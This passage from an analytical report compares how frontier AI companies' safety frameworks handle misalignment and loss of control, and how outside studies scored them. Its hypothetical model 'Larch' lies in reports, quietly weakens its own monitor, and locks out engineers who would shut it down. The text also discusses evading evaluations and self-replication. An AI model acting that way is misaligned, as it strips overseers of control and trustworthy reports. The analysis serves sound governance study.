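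In 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (Microsoft's framework has the same title), which explains how OpenAI meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. The *Preparedness Framework* remains the company's own approach to the most serious risks. The governance framework makes loss of control one of four risk categories. OpenAI defines it much as the EU Code of Practice does, and includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

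The two documents also set different thresholds for harm. The *Preparedness Framework* covers thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The governance framework includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, so a large industrial accident caused by a model that evaded control could fall under the governance framework but not the *Preparedness Framework*.

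For loss of control, the governance framework has three tiers:

| Tier | Ability to work alone | Ability to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completes complex, multi-step tasks, but not at the level of a human expert | Deceives in narrow scenarios with heavy prompting |
| 2 | Roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks | Reliably evades many evaluation methods, including chain-of-thought monitoring |
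| 3 | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, over long periods | Monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control |

Tier 3 is close to the level 2 that Google DeepMind dropped in the same year. The tiers are more specific than OpenAI's research categories, but they combine coding and deception, two abilities that may not develop together. The framework does not explain where to put a model that is expert at one and poor at the other.

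A model that can reliably evade evaluations might use that ability to look like a tier 1 model instead of a tier 2 model. OpenAI partly addresses this by treating the result of a one-time capability test as a lower bound on what the model can do. It has also sometimes treated a threshold as crossed because it could not rule out that the model had crossed it.

OpenAI describes the tiers as exploratory, except those concerning self-improvement. It promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but it does not tie specific safeguards to each tier. The combined documents are still classified as "named with threshold", mostly because of the cybersecurity rule.

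By the summer of 2026, OpenAI was adopting safeguards that its published *Preparedness Framework* did not specifically require. In August, after a security incident, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach than the current framework and would revise it. It had begun to require monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models above a certain general ability use tools, whether or not those models had reached the High level for cybersecurity. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring used a substantial amount of computing power, equal to about 20% of that used by the activity being monitored. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* included alignment testing among its measures for internal deployment.

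### From automated research to sabotage

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is the oldest of the twelve frameworks, and for most of its history it addressed misalignment indirectly. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* criticized version 2.0, released in October 2024, for omitting scheming and control, apart from a note that autonomous replication might deserve attention. It also pointed out that the original policy aimed at "containment", which was meant to cover both a model copying itself out and theft of the model, while version 2.0 referred only to security.

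Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) named misalignment risk and set a capability level for responding to it, but did so under its threshold for automated AI R&D. The policy's risk domains were weapons and automated AI R&D, with cyber operations under investigation. If a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, Anthropic had to produce an "affirmative case" that identified the most pressing risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how it had reduced them.

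That threshold could have required the case too late, because a model might be able to sabotage the company's work well before it could replace a researcher.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives misalignment its own threshold, "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". This is version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February and introduced the main components: recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports. Anthropic revised it four times by July.

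An AI system meets this threshold when people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system, if directed to do so deliberately or by accident, could commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. The hospital's Larch would not qualify, since losing the hospital's backups would be terrible for patients but not endanger the world. The same model might qualify if Anthropic used it throughout its research, where the model could manipulate the training of its successors or the evidence about their safety. Anthropic expects such cases to arise first inside AI companies.

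This threshold comes closer than the others to the conditions that Bengio and colleagues set out for severe loss of control. Its definition includes both capability and opportunity, since reliance and access depend on where people have deployed the model. Propensity is part of the response, in which Anthropic says that a developer should make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out such sabotage. At first the argument might be that the model is not capable enough. Later it would probably need a combination of restrictions on what models can access, code review, monitoring, tests showing that a model cannot sabotage unnoticed, and evidence that it isn't inclined to deceive.

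Version 3.4 sets a separate, much higher threshold for automated AI R&D. A model meets this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, automation is a plausible cause, and the trend is likely to accelerate further.

"Double" means two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Because gains multiply, a doubled rate would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) rather than an 18-fold gain in a single year.

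Past this threshold, the argument for safety has to meet a higher standard, because AI systems may be doing much of the research that supports it. Anthropic advises developers to consider that models may have manipulated much of the key evidence. Its own plans include logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by employees and models.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy gives the most developed account of misalignment risk of the six frameworks, but its commitments are weaker than its predecessor's. The earlier policy committed Anthropic to keeping risk at acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The new one separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. For the misalignment threshold, the company plans to publish its systems'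 capabilities and propensities, its monitoring practices and its view of the overall risk. It expects to meet the recommended standard but does not guarantee it.

Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. The report must cover public models, as well as internal models that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated R&D than those in earlier reports. If Anthropic finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of either kind than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. External review is compulsory when a report covers a model past the AI R&D threshold and omits important information. Otherwise, it is compulsory only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, requests it, and that review may be private. Anthropic promises to delay development if it has,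 or will soon have, a model past the AI R&D threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. If a model crosses only the misalignment threshold, Anthropic must explain itself but does not have to delay development.

Both versions are graded "named with threshold". The grades record whether a company must respond, and an obligation to publish counts as a response. But readers who care most about halting a dangerous model might reasonably prefer the 2025 text.

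### A limit on lying

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* had the plainest threshold of all. As METR quotes it, the framework covers two major categories, malicious use and loss of control, with numerical limits that xAI "may utilize". For loss of control, the limit was a rate of dishonest answers below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure.

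MASK compares two answers. Testers first ask a neutral question to find out what the model believes, then ask again in a situation that gives it a reason to say something else. Suppose Larch says, when asked neutrally, that the hospital has no working backups. Testers then tell it to act as the hospital's spokesperson and reassure a journalist. If it now says that the backups are safe, it has lied. If it had wrongly believed all along that the backups were safe, the same statement would be a mistake rather than a lie. The method therefore separates honesty from accuracy, which is an advantage because a more knowledgeable model can otherwise look more honest just by being right more often.

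The difficulty is the number. Take a version of the test with 1,000 questions:

| Model | Lies | Other answers | Dishonesty rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 499 | 501 | 49.9% | Pass |
| B | 500 | 500 | 50% | Fail |
| C | 100, all about its own actions | 900 | 10% | Pass |

Model A lies almost half the time and passes. If evasive answers do not count as lies, it would still pass even if most of its other 501 answers were evasive.

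Suppose Larch lied in 49% of its reports on tasks that had gone badly, and the hospital received one such report every night for a month. About 15 of the 30 reports would be false. If the reports were independent, the chance of five honest ones in a row would be 0.51⁵, or about 3.5%. No hospital could run its storage that way. The example overstates how often Larch would lie on an ordinary night, because MASK deliberately creates pressure to lie, but a false report would also do the most damage under pressure.

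Model C is arguably the most worrying of the three. It is truthful about everything except what it has done, yet it passes with 40 percentage points to spare. A company looking for loss of control would care about those 100 answers, which the average obscures. A separate limit on questions about the model's own conduct would solve this, but a stricter overall limit would not unless it was below 10%.

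MASK tests honesty, but dishonesty is only part of the risk of losing control of a model. A model could openly refuse to shut down without lying. A weak model could do badly on MASK and pose no threat, because it isn't capable enough to do harm by lying. A model that recognised MASK as a test could answer honestly there and lie elsewhere.

Unlike most of the other thresholds, xAI's limit does measure a propensity directly. Outsiders can also check it, because a stated score on a named benchmark leaves less room for interpretation than a phrase like "cannot rule out". METR counts xAI among the companies with conditions for halting deployment, but not among those with conditions for halting development. The framework is graded as "named with threshold", which shows that this grade can require little.

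### A heading without a level, and a level without the heading

Naver and Magic illustrate the difference between the two middle grades. According to METR's summary, Naver's *AI Safety Framework* covers two risk domains, loss of control and misuse. METR lists Naver among the companies with conditions for halting deployment but not among the nine with capability thresholds, so its framework is graded "named without threshold". Naver could presumably withhold Larch because of fears about control, but its reviewers would have to decide how much stealth or autonomy was too much.

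The *AGI Readiness Policy* of Magic, a start-up that develops coding models, describes four threat models: cyberattack, AI R&D, biological weapons and "autonomous replication and adaptation". The last refers to a model that can copy itself across servers, manage its own operation and earn the money to keep running. Magic gave examples of ability levels that would call for strong safeguards, and promised to develop detailed tests before deploying frontier coding models.

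Replication is a better proxy for misalignment than Amazon's threshold for automated research. A model that can keep itself running elsewhere could survive its developer's attempt to shut it down, which is loss of control by almost any definition. But a criminal could also order a model to replicate, so the ability alone does not show who initiated the replication. OpenAI's research category for the same ability explicitly includes a model acting "at its own initiative". Magic's threat model, as METR presents it, does not specify who would initiate the replication, so Magic's grade is proxy only.

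### How the six compare

| Company and version | What stands in for misalignment | What the company must do | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 3.1 (April 2026) | Stealth and situational awareness | Assess the risk periodically, and deploy only if it is acceptable or dangerous propensities are very unlikely | Named with threshold |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) and governance framework (2026) | High cyber capability, plus exploratory tiers for autonomy and deception | Put misalignment safeguards in place before large-scale internal use | Named with threshold |
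| Anthropic, 3.4 (July 2026) | Reliance and access, with moderate autonomy and subterfuge | Publish an analysis of the risk | Named with threshold |
| xAI, as of December 2025 | Rate of lying on MASK | Keep the rate below 1 in 2 | Named with threshold |
| Naver, as of December 2025 | Nothing specific | Decide case by case | Named without threshold |
| Magic, as of December 2025 | Ability to replicate | Apply strong safeguards | Proxy only |

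Frameworks with the top grade set very different thresholds. Larch could stay within xAI's limit and still reach Google DeepMind's level if it was usually truthful but skilled at evading monitors. A model that lied often but was bad at evading monitors would exceed xAI's limit without reaching Google DeepMind's level. Of the four thresholds, xAI's is the easiest to check and probably the least protective.

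The companies have little in common. Google DeepMind belongs to one of the largest companies in the world, while Magic is a small start-up. Naver is a South Korean internet company, and the other five are American or American-owned. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have published alignment research for years. Naver and Magic have no comparable record, and xAI was founded only in 2023.

Neither size nor country therefore distinguishes this group from the companies that left misalignment out, which included large American companies and smaller firms abroad. Research experience explains the difference better, since the three companies with the longest records in alignment wrote the most detailed provisions. But it doesn't explain Naver, which had loss of control as a main category before Microsoft or Meta did.

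## What outside scoring studies found

Three non-profit organisations have compared the frameworks using fixed methods, and their results can be used to check the grades given so far. They mostly agree on which companies mention loss of control, but differ on borderline cases such as Microsoft and Nvidia. Two also rated the companies' plans for dealing with the risk, and both gave low ratings.

### How the studies worked

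The most detailed comparison comes from SaferAI, which specialises in AI risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They used 2025 versions of the frameworks, including Google DeepMind's version 3.0 and Anthropic's version 2.2, so their scores predate the revisions in which Microsoft and Meta added loss of control.

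Scores on each criterion run from 0% to 100%. A score of 10% means that a framework barely acknowledges the criterion, 25% that it partially addresses it, and 50% that it addresses it moderately well but leaves important gaps. Firm promises score higher than phrases like "we may consider". Two researchers split the initial scoring, two others reviewed all 780 scores, and SaferAI published its reasoning for each.

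Overall scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that matched the best of the twelve companies on every criterion would still score only a little over half. However, Stelling and colleagues set a deliberately demanding standard and accept that low scores may be natural for such a young field.

The overall score is a poor guide to how well a framework covers misalignment, because little of the score depends on that subject. Coverage of known risks counts for 5% of the total (0.25 × 0.4 × 0.5) and measures against loss of control for 3.75% (0.25 × 0.5 × 0.3), so a company could ignore loss of control and still do well. G42, whose framework does not cover misalignment, came third with 24%, mostly because of its governance. The paper discloses that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework.

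METR's December 2025 comparison quotes the frameworks side by side and records which elements each one contains, but does not score them. It can therefore show that a company has a threshold, but not whether the threshold is any good.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies much more on judgement. Seven outside experts give companies letter grades in six domains, using evidence on 37 indicators, and each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. The domain on safety frameworks uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence, although the experts do their own grading. Agreement between the two studies is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent.

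### What counts as coverage

To score well on risk coverage, a framework had to include cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; and automated AI R&D or loss of control. SaferAI gave extra credit for dividing loss of control into specific problems such as deception or self-replication. OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored 75%, Anthropic, xAI and Magic scored 50%, six others scored 25%, and Cohere scored 10%.

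Those six include companies that treated misalignment very differently. Naver made loss of control one of its two risk domains and Meta left it out, but both scored 25%. Because the criterion scores breadth, a company could make up for omitting one risk by including another. Microsoft and Nvidia both covered weapons and cyberattack, but Microsoft's third risk was autonomy and Nvidia's was manipulation. Giving them the same score is reasonable for general risk coverage, but Microsoft came closer to covering misalignment because it at least tracked autonomy, a proxy for it.

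Going by the headings in METR's table of threat models, eleven of the twelve frameworks cover biological or chemical weapons and six cover some form of automated AI research, but only four cover misalignment, loss of control or self-replication. The table lists "Advanced Autonomy (including AI R&D)" for Microsoft. For Nvidia, it lists the four named hazards and adds that the risk categories also depend on a model's level of autonomy, but METR does not count Nvidia among the nine companies with capability thresholds. Neither entry mentions the model's own aims.

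METR says some policies, but not all, evaluate autonomous replication and deceptive alignment. Replication used to be more prominent. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, gave it as a typical example of a threshold, alongside weapons and cyberattack. OpenAI has since moved replication to a research category, and most of the frameworks published after Seoul never included it.

METR's definition of deceptive alignment is also narrow, covering only a model that appears to share its developers' objectives while they are watching and secretly pursues conflicting objectives of its own. The hospital's Larch might not qualify, because it deceived people to meet a target the staff had given it. A company could test for deceptive alignment in this sense and still miss a good deal of misaligned behaviour.

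The studies disagree most about OpenAI. METR's table lists AI self-improvement as its only autonomy-related threat model. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI a top score for coverage because it had separated out long-range autonomy, sandbagging, replication and undermining safeguards. They wrongly call these "tracked" subcategories in one passage, but correctly call them research categories elsewhere. METR's table therefore makes OpenAI look less interested in misalignment than it was, and SaferAI's top score may make it look more committed than it was.

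SaferAI is also inconsistent about whether automated AI R&D is a kind of loss of control. The main text gives it as an example, but the detailed notes on Amazon, which had a threshold for automated AI R&D, list loss of control among the risks Amazon left out. The reading in the notes seems better, since Amazon was worried about what people would do with the results of automated research. The same notes say Amazon omitted nuclear and radiological risks, immediately after crediting it with covering both. Readers can catch such slips only because SaferAI published its reasoning, which is to its credit.

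The companies with the most careful methods for choosing risks did not always have the best coverage. Google DeepMind included misalignment, while Meta's definitions ruled it out from the start. Yet Meta scored 41% for risk modelling, the highest of the twelve companies, and Google DeepMind scored 13%. When the Future of Life Institute compared how five companies identified risks in 2025, it also credited Meta with a step-by-step method and found that Google DeepMind had not described any formal process for choosing its domains.

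Hardly any company had a procedure for finding risks it had not already thought of. Nine of the twelve scored zero for looking for unknown risks before release, and none scored above 10%. Meta scored much higher, at 75%, for having a way to incorporate new risks it found after release. It added loss of control to its framework in 2026, so it may have deserved that score.

Most companies also did little to justify leaving risks out. When SaferAI scored them on this, only OpenAI (50%), Anthropic (25%) and G42 (25%) scored above 10%, and Microsoft and Amazon scored zero. Meta had published its criteria for including a risk but did not show how the excluded risks failed to meet them.

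### Plans for dealing with loss of control

SaferAI scores safeguards against misuse separately from what it calls assurance processes, which provide positive evidence that a model will not cause harm even if it is able to.

To get full marks for Larch, a developer would have to say at what level of ability Larch needs these processes, and give technical milestones showing that they will be ready in time. It would have to explain how it will test whether the processes work, for example by building a model that misbehaves on purpose and checking that they catch it. It would also have to state and test its assumptions, such as that Larch's written reasoning reflects its actual reasoning.

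No company came close to meeting this criterion. The median score was 6%, compared with 25% for safeguards against misuse. A related criterion in the table covers whether the company set a standard for this evidence when the danger comes from the model's own actions.

| Company | Grade of coverage in 2025 | Risk coverage | Standard for the evidence | Measures against loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
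| OpenAI | Named with threshold | 75% | 50% | 30% |
| Google DeepMind | Named with threshold | 75% | 25% | 22% |
| Anthropic | Named with threshold | 50% | 10% | 14% |
| xAI | Named with threshold | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Naver | Named without threshold | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Magic | Proxy only | 50% | 0% | 5% |
| Amazon | Proxy only | 25% | 0% | 10% |
| Microsoft | Proxy only | 25% | 0% | 5% |
| Meta | Absent | 25% | 0% | 8% |
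| Nvidia | Absent | 25% | 0% | 7% |
| G42 | Absent | 25% | 0% | 2% |
| Cohere | Absent | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Only the four companies whose frameworks name misalignment or loss of control with a threshold scored above zero for setting a standard, which is some evidence that the grades reflect a real difference in the texts. But a standard is of little use without measures to meet it, and xAI scored 25% for its standard and zero for its measures.

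The six companies that addressed misalignment or a close proxy for it (the first six in the table) averaged 54% for risk coverage, and the six that left it out averaged 23%. For measures against loss of control, the averages were 12% and 5%, so the gap between the groups shrinks from about 32 percentage points to about 6. The first group scored a little over twice as high both times, but that ratio means little for the loss-of-control scores, because 10% stands for a bare acknowledgement.

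OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic account for all of the remaining gap. xAI, Naver and Magic averaged less than 2%, lower than the companies that had left misalignment out. This doesn't mean that Amazon or Meta was better prepared than xAI. Differences of a few points probably reflect passing comments, such as Meta's remark that deception could spoil test results, which earned part of its 8%.

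Even the three highest-scoring companies mostly described research they hoped to do. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic promised an affirmative case for safety without a plan for producing one, and that Google DeepMind said it was "actively researching approaches" to models at its higher misalignment level. OpenAI scored best because it listed the kinds of claim that could show a misaligned model to be safe, but these are goals for the model's behaviour, not measurable tests.

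How much the companies are to blame for this is debatable. Nobody yet knows how to prove that a capable model is safe, so companies can't commit to a method for doing it. SaferAI acknowledges this. Security measures score much better, up to 74% for Amazon, partly because companies can adopt them from ordinary cybersecurity. Still, a company that lacks a solution can publish milestones for finding one, or say what it will do if it reaches the threshold before then.

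The scores also measure only what a company wrote down, so a company that broke its promises could score well. SaferAI gives the example of xAI, which committed in its framework to share its evaluations but released Grok 4 without a report on them. The criteria don't test quality either, so a company can earn credit for a threshold that is far too high.

### Grades for the revised frameworks

Cumming (2025) announced the winter edition of the *AI Safety Index* on 2 December 2025 in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. That edition graded eight companies when Meta's framework still covered only weapons and cyberattack. Meta had added loss of control by the summer edition of July 2026. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence for the summer edition until 3 June, so the experts saw Meta's new framework, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's, and version 3.2 of Anthropic's.

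Outside reviewers graded nine companies, five of which had published frameworks. Two of the grading domains bear on misalignment. One covers the frameworks, and the other, existential safety, covers a company's strategy for controlling very advanced AI, its internal controls for detecting and preventing misalignment, and its safety research.

| Company | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|
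| Anthropic | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | D |
| Meta | C- | F |
| xAI | D | F |

All five companies scored worse on existential safety than on their frameworks. The existential safety domain covers planning but also gives credit for research and for supporting outside researchers. According to the index, the top three scored above the rest only because of their work in those two areas. Without that credit, the gap between them and Meta would presumably be even smaller.

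Meta is the most useful case because it had just made the change. Its overall rank rose from sixth to fourth, and the reviewers approved of its starting to engage with frontier risks. Meta now tests for loss of control in two stages, first checking whether a model has the minimum abilities for a threat scenario and then trying it on harder, more realistic tasks. It also considers the model's propensities. In one respect this is more specific than its treatment of chemical and biological weapons, for which the index found no disclosed performance thresholds. The reviewers still failed Meta on existential safety. The index counts Meta's loss-of-control provisions among several "constructive attempts" across the industry, which the panel judged "entirely inadequate".

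xAI had the heading long before Meta did, and a numerical limit to go with it. The reviewers found no procedure connecting a breach of xAI's thresholds to a decision about deployment, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, although other things contributed to that, including a failing grade for current harms. It also did not return the institute's survey, for the first time since the first edition.

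One reviewer objected to the leading companies' preferred remedies because "detection is not prevention". This is a fair criticism of a framework that relies mainly on monitoring a model's chain of thought. Detecting that the model is about to delete backups helps only if something then stops it. A company could meet the objection by specifying what the monitor can block and who responds to an alarm.

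These grades are harder to check than SaferAI's scores because the institute averages the experts' grades and keeps the individual ones confidential. The index also has no separate grade for loss of control. It does not cover Microsoft, so it can't show whether the company's February 2026 revision added anything beyond a new heading. SaferAI updated its own ratings in July 2026.

The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some now made a pause depend on what their competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had replaced it. The change matters more for loss of control than for misuse, because companies can still use filters and account bans against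 misuse, but a company with no proven safeguard against a misaligned model can do little except promise not to build or use it.

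## The reasons companies gave

Companies rarely explain why they leave a risk out of a framework. Meta came closest in 2025, when it published the criteria a risk had to meet. Cohere gave a shorter argument, Amazon offered a definition, and Nvidia described a method. The heads of Meta and Nvidia have also publicly described how they see the danger, but they made the remarks below long after their companies had chosen what to cover.

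### Meta's four criteria

Meta considered a risk for its first framework only if it was plausible (with a scenario that testers could simulate), catastrophic, net new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. "Net new" meant that existing tools did not already make the outcome possible at that scale, for that kind of attacker, or at that cost.

Meta wanted a framework that it could implement and base on evidence. It also wanted to focus on the most urgent outcomes instead of "spreading efforts across a wide range of theoretical risks" that its technology might never plausibly present. It did not name these risks, but misalignment is an obvious candidate.

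This does not fully explain the omission, because Meta included weapons and cyber outcomes that it said "do not reflect current capabilities of our models". A risk could therefore qualify because of what later models might do. To exclude misalignment as implausible, Meta would have had to think it less likely than those outcomes even in later models, and it gave no argument for that.

When Meta revised the framework in 2026, it kept three of the criteria word for word and changed only "net new", which is now judged against what people could do with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI". Under the 2025 wording, if a rival had already released a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon, Meta could have argued that the outcome was no longer new because an existing tool made it possible. The added phrase closes that loophole, so the outcome would still count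 as new.

Meta also dropped the remark about theoretical risks and now describes its approach as "enabling systematic evaluation of emergent, less substantiated risks". It added loss of control in the same revision, though neither edit required this.

### Two scenarios put through the criteria

In one of Meta's scenarios, a small group of people with low or moderate skill uses a model to carry out complex laboratory work and produces a known biological weapon of medium impact.

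For misalignment, the loss of one hospital group's backups is too small a harm. Suppose instead that Larch's developer has it write the software that monitors the company's models. Under pressure to finish, Larch weakens the monitor so that it won't report Larch's own shortcuts. Larch's successors train under the weakened monitor and learn to hide far more. Power companies in several countries come to rely on them. One successor, trying to keep meeting its targets, locks out the engineers who would have switched it off, and a long blackout kills thousands of people.

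It is fairly easy to show plausibility for the weapon. Testers can run what Meta calls an uplift study, in which one group attempts a task with the model's help and a control group attempts it with only existing resources. Meta's scenarios cover only "an essential part of the end-to-end pathway", so testers don't have to simulate an attack. If the model can't help people complete that part, they still can't bring about the outcome.

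Testers could also simulate an essential part of the Larch scenario by giving Larch a copy of the company's code, the monitoring job and a tight deadline, and seeing whether it weakens the monitor. The criterion, as worded, requires no more than that.

A stricter assessor might still fail the scenario at this point. Good behaviour in a test would prove little, since Larch might have recognised the test. Ordering it to sabotage the monitor would show only whether it could. Experts also disagree about whether a model would kill on a large scale unprompted, whereas nobody doubts that some people want to. The later steps also involve models that don't exist yet.

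Both scenarios are catastrophic, though Larch's role in the blackout is indirect. Meta limited its first framework to outcomes that could arise as a "direct result" of a model's development or release. Under that limit, an assessor could blame the blackout on the successor, and then nobody would have a reason to stop Larch.

The biological weapon counts as net new only because novices make it. States have built such weapons without AI, but novices generally cannot. The Larch scenario counts as net new more easily, because losing control of an AI system requires an AI system. But the phrase "by that threat actor" fits Larch awkwardly, because nobody in the scenario is attacking anyone.

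The last criterion depends on when the outcome begins. For the weapon, Meta's listed outcome is proliferation, which causes no immediate harm but presumably qualifies because nobody can take the knowledge back. With Larch, the blackout would be immediate, but the weakened monitor would do no visible damage for months, and an engineer who noticed it could repair it in an afternoon. The scenario therefore fails the criterion if the assessor treats the weakened monitor as the outcome and assumes that someone will notice it. That assumption is optimistic, because Larch altered the monitor in a way meant to avoid notice.

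Misalignment can meet all four criteria on a fair reading, but a sceptic could argue that it fails the first or the last. Meta did not publish its own assessment. In 2026 it dealt with the problem of distant harms by treating the failure of a control mechanism as the outcome, assuming that catastrophe would eventually follow.

### Measurable risks and large ones

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected to criteria of this kind after OpenAI adopted them, because they restrict a framework to specific, named and measurable risks. A company may then put off dealing with a danger until it is too late.

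Suppose testers can measure a cyber risk well and put it at a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths, an expected loss of 100 lives. They can't measure a misalignment risk, but they guess that it has a 0.1% to 5% chance of causing 10 million deaths, an expected loss of 10,000 to 500,000 lives. Even the lowest expected loss from misalignment is 100 times that of the cyber risk, yet a rule that admits only measurable risks would include only the cyber risk.

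The criterion about remedies has a similar weakness. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* traces the criterion to Meta and partly defends it, on the grounds that people's ability to deal with a harm after it starts is a good reason to leave that harm out. The essay's concern is persuasion, because people persuaded by a model may no longer want to undo the harm. The problem is more severe for loss of control. A slow loss of control seems remediable only if people can still step in, and the harm is the loss of that ability.

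The best argument for omitting misalignment risk is that a threshold doesn't constrain a company if nobody can measure whether a model has crossed it. For example, a rule might halt development if a model acquires dangerous aims. If the tests are inconclusive, the safety team may think the model might have crossed the line while the product team thinks it hasn't. The rule gives them no way to settle the disagreement, so the company will probably decide based on its release date. It would then get credit for a strict promise that never constrained it. A limit on successful simulated cyberattacks is far less ambitious, but everyone can see when a model exceeds it.

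This is a good reason not to claim a threshold that doesn't exist, but a weaker reason to leave the risk out, since a company can still name a risk, fund research on it and say what it will do until it has a test. Meta included other risks even though it admitted that evaluation science could not yet provide "definitive quantitative metrics for uplift", and it relied on experts and senior staff to judge whether a model was dangerous. They could at least compare results with a control group, and no equally simple comparison exists for a model's aims.

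### OpenAI's version of the criteria

Two months after Meta's first framework, OpenAI published five criteria for its tracked categories and acknowledged in a footnote that Meta's framework had partly informed them. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presented the criteria as a way to decide which capabilities it should prioritise preparing for.

| Criterion | Meta, February 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
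|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal pathway, with a scenario that testers can simulate | A causal pathway |
| Measurable | No separate criterion | Tests that closely track the potential for harm |
| Catastrophic or severe | Large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects | A plausible threat model that would create severe harm |
| Net new | Impossible with existing tools | Impossible with existing tools (for example, those of 2021) and without frontier AI |
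| Instantaneous or irremediable | Felt immediately, or no feasible remedy | The same |

The wording of OpenAI's criteria is nearly identical to Meta's in places, particularly in the last criterion, where OpenAI mainly replaced "catastrophic impacts" with "severe harms". OpenAI also turned Meta's demand for a simulation into a separate criterion about measurement, which if anything makes it harder for misalignment to meet the criteria. Meta's 2026 change to "net new" resembles OpenAI's wording, so Meta may have borrowed from OpenAI too.

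OpenAI's scope nevertheless differed from Meta's. OpenAI tracked AI self-improvement, which it called a "plausible, net new, and potentially irremediable risk". It listed risks to "maintaining human control of the AI system itself" among the dangers at the highest level. Meta had mentioned automated AI R&D only as something that might make a model more capable than it appeared in tests.

The criteria did affect how OpenAI treated misalignment, because they kept sandbagging, undermining safeguards and long-range autonomy among its research categories, which it names and researches but sets no thresholds for. OpenAI explained that some capabilities needed more threat modelling before it could measure them rigorously, while others did no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against other risks. It also put nuclear and radiological weapons in this group, clearly not because their potential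 harm was too small.

OpenAI and Meta used nearly identical criteria to select risks, but OpenAI named deception as a risk while Meta treated it as a nuisance for testers. The companies' starting points probably explain this difference better than the criteria do, since criteria can only remove risks that someone has already listed. OpenAI had tracked autonomy since 2023, so the subject was already on its list when it applied the criteria. It also defined thresholds by what a system might help someone do or "might be able to do on its own". Meta began with catastrophic outcomes and asked how different actors might use a model to cause them.

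Meta's focus on attackers was common. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes threat modelling in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) as a method adapted from cybersecurity and national security for working out how "various threat actors might leverage frontier AI". Threat modelling in those fields normally assumes an adversary. Meta may have adopted that assumption along with the method, without ever deciding that models themselves were safe. The report appeared four months after Meta's framework, so it is evidence of common practice among companies, but not of where Meta got the idea.

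### Business use, misuse and individual products

When it announced its framework, Cohere (2025) said more bluntly, "We are not focused on speculative risks". In the framework, Cohere argued that studies of dangerous future capabilities used immature methods and often lacked a clear threat model. For example, it said existing research on biological risk looked at access to information but not at the rest of the chain that leads to harm, and did not systematically compare language models with other sources such as the internet.

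Cohere was more consistent than Meta, because it doubted the evidence on both weapons and autonomy and set no threshold for either. Its argument about business use is less convincing. Cohere rated malware as unlikely in enterprise use because employers usually control what staff may do with company tools. Those controls restrain dishonest employees, but the hospital in the Larch example is also an enterprise, and it gave the model private data and the authority to act on it. Business use may make some misuse less likely, but it may also let a misaligned model do more damage.

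Once someone has documented a model deceiving its operators in ordinary use, misalignment meets Cohere's standard of what people can observe "today", and Cohere would need another reason to leave it out.

Amazon said its framework dealt with severe risks "unique to frontier AI models as they scale in size and capability". Misalignment arguably fits that description better than chemical weapons, which long predate AI. But Amazon gave no reason for limiting its thresholds to capabilities that do harm "if misused".

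In October 2025, Amazon had another chance to explain why its framework omits misalignment. The form for its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) asked how it defines and classifies AI risks, and Amazon answered that it uses the thresholds in its framework. This is circular, because it defines the risks as whatever the thresholds cover, and the thresholds cover misuse. Asked how it handles emerging risks, Amazon again mentioned those that "can arise from misuse". Amazon had evidently settled on this wording by then, but that doesn't show that anyone there considered misalignment and rejected it.

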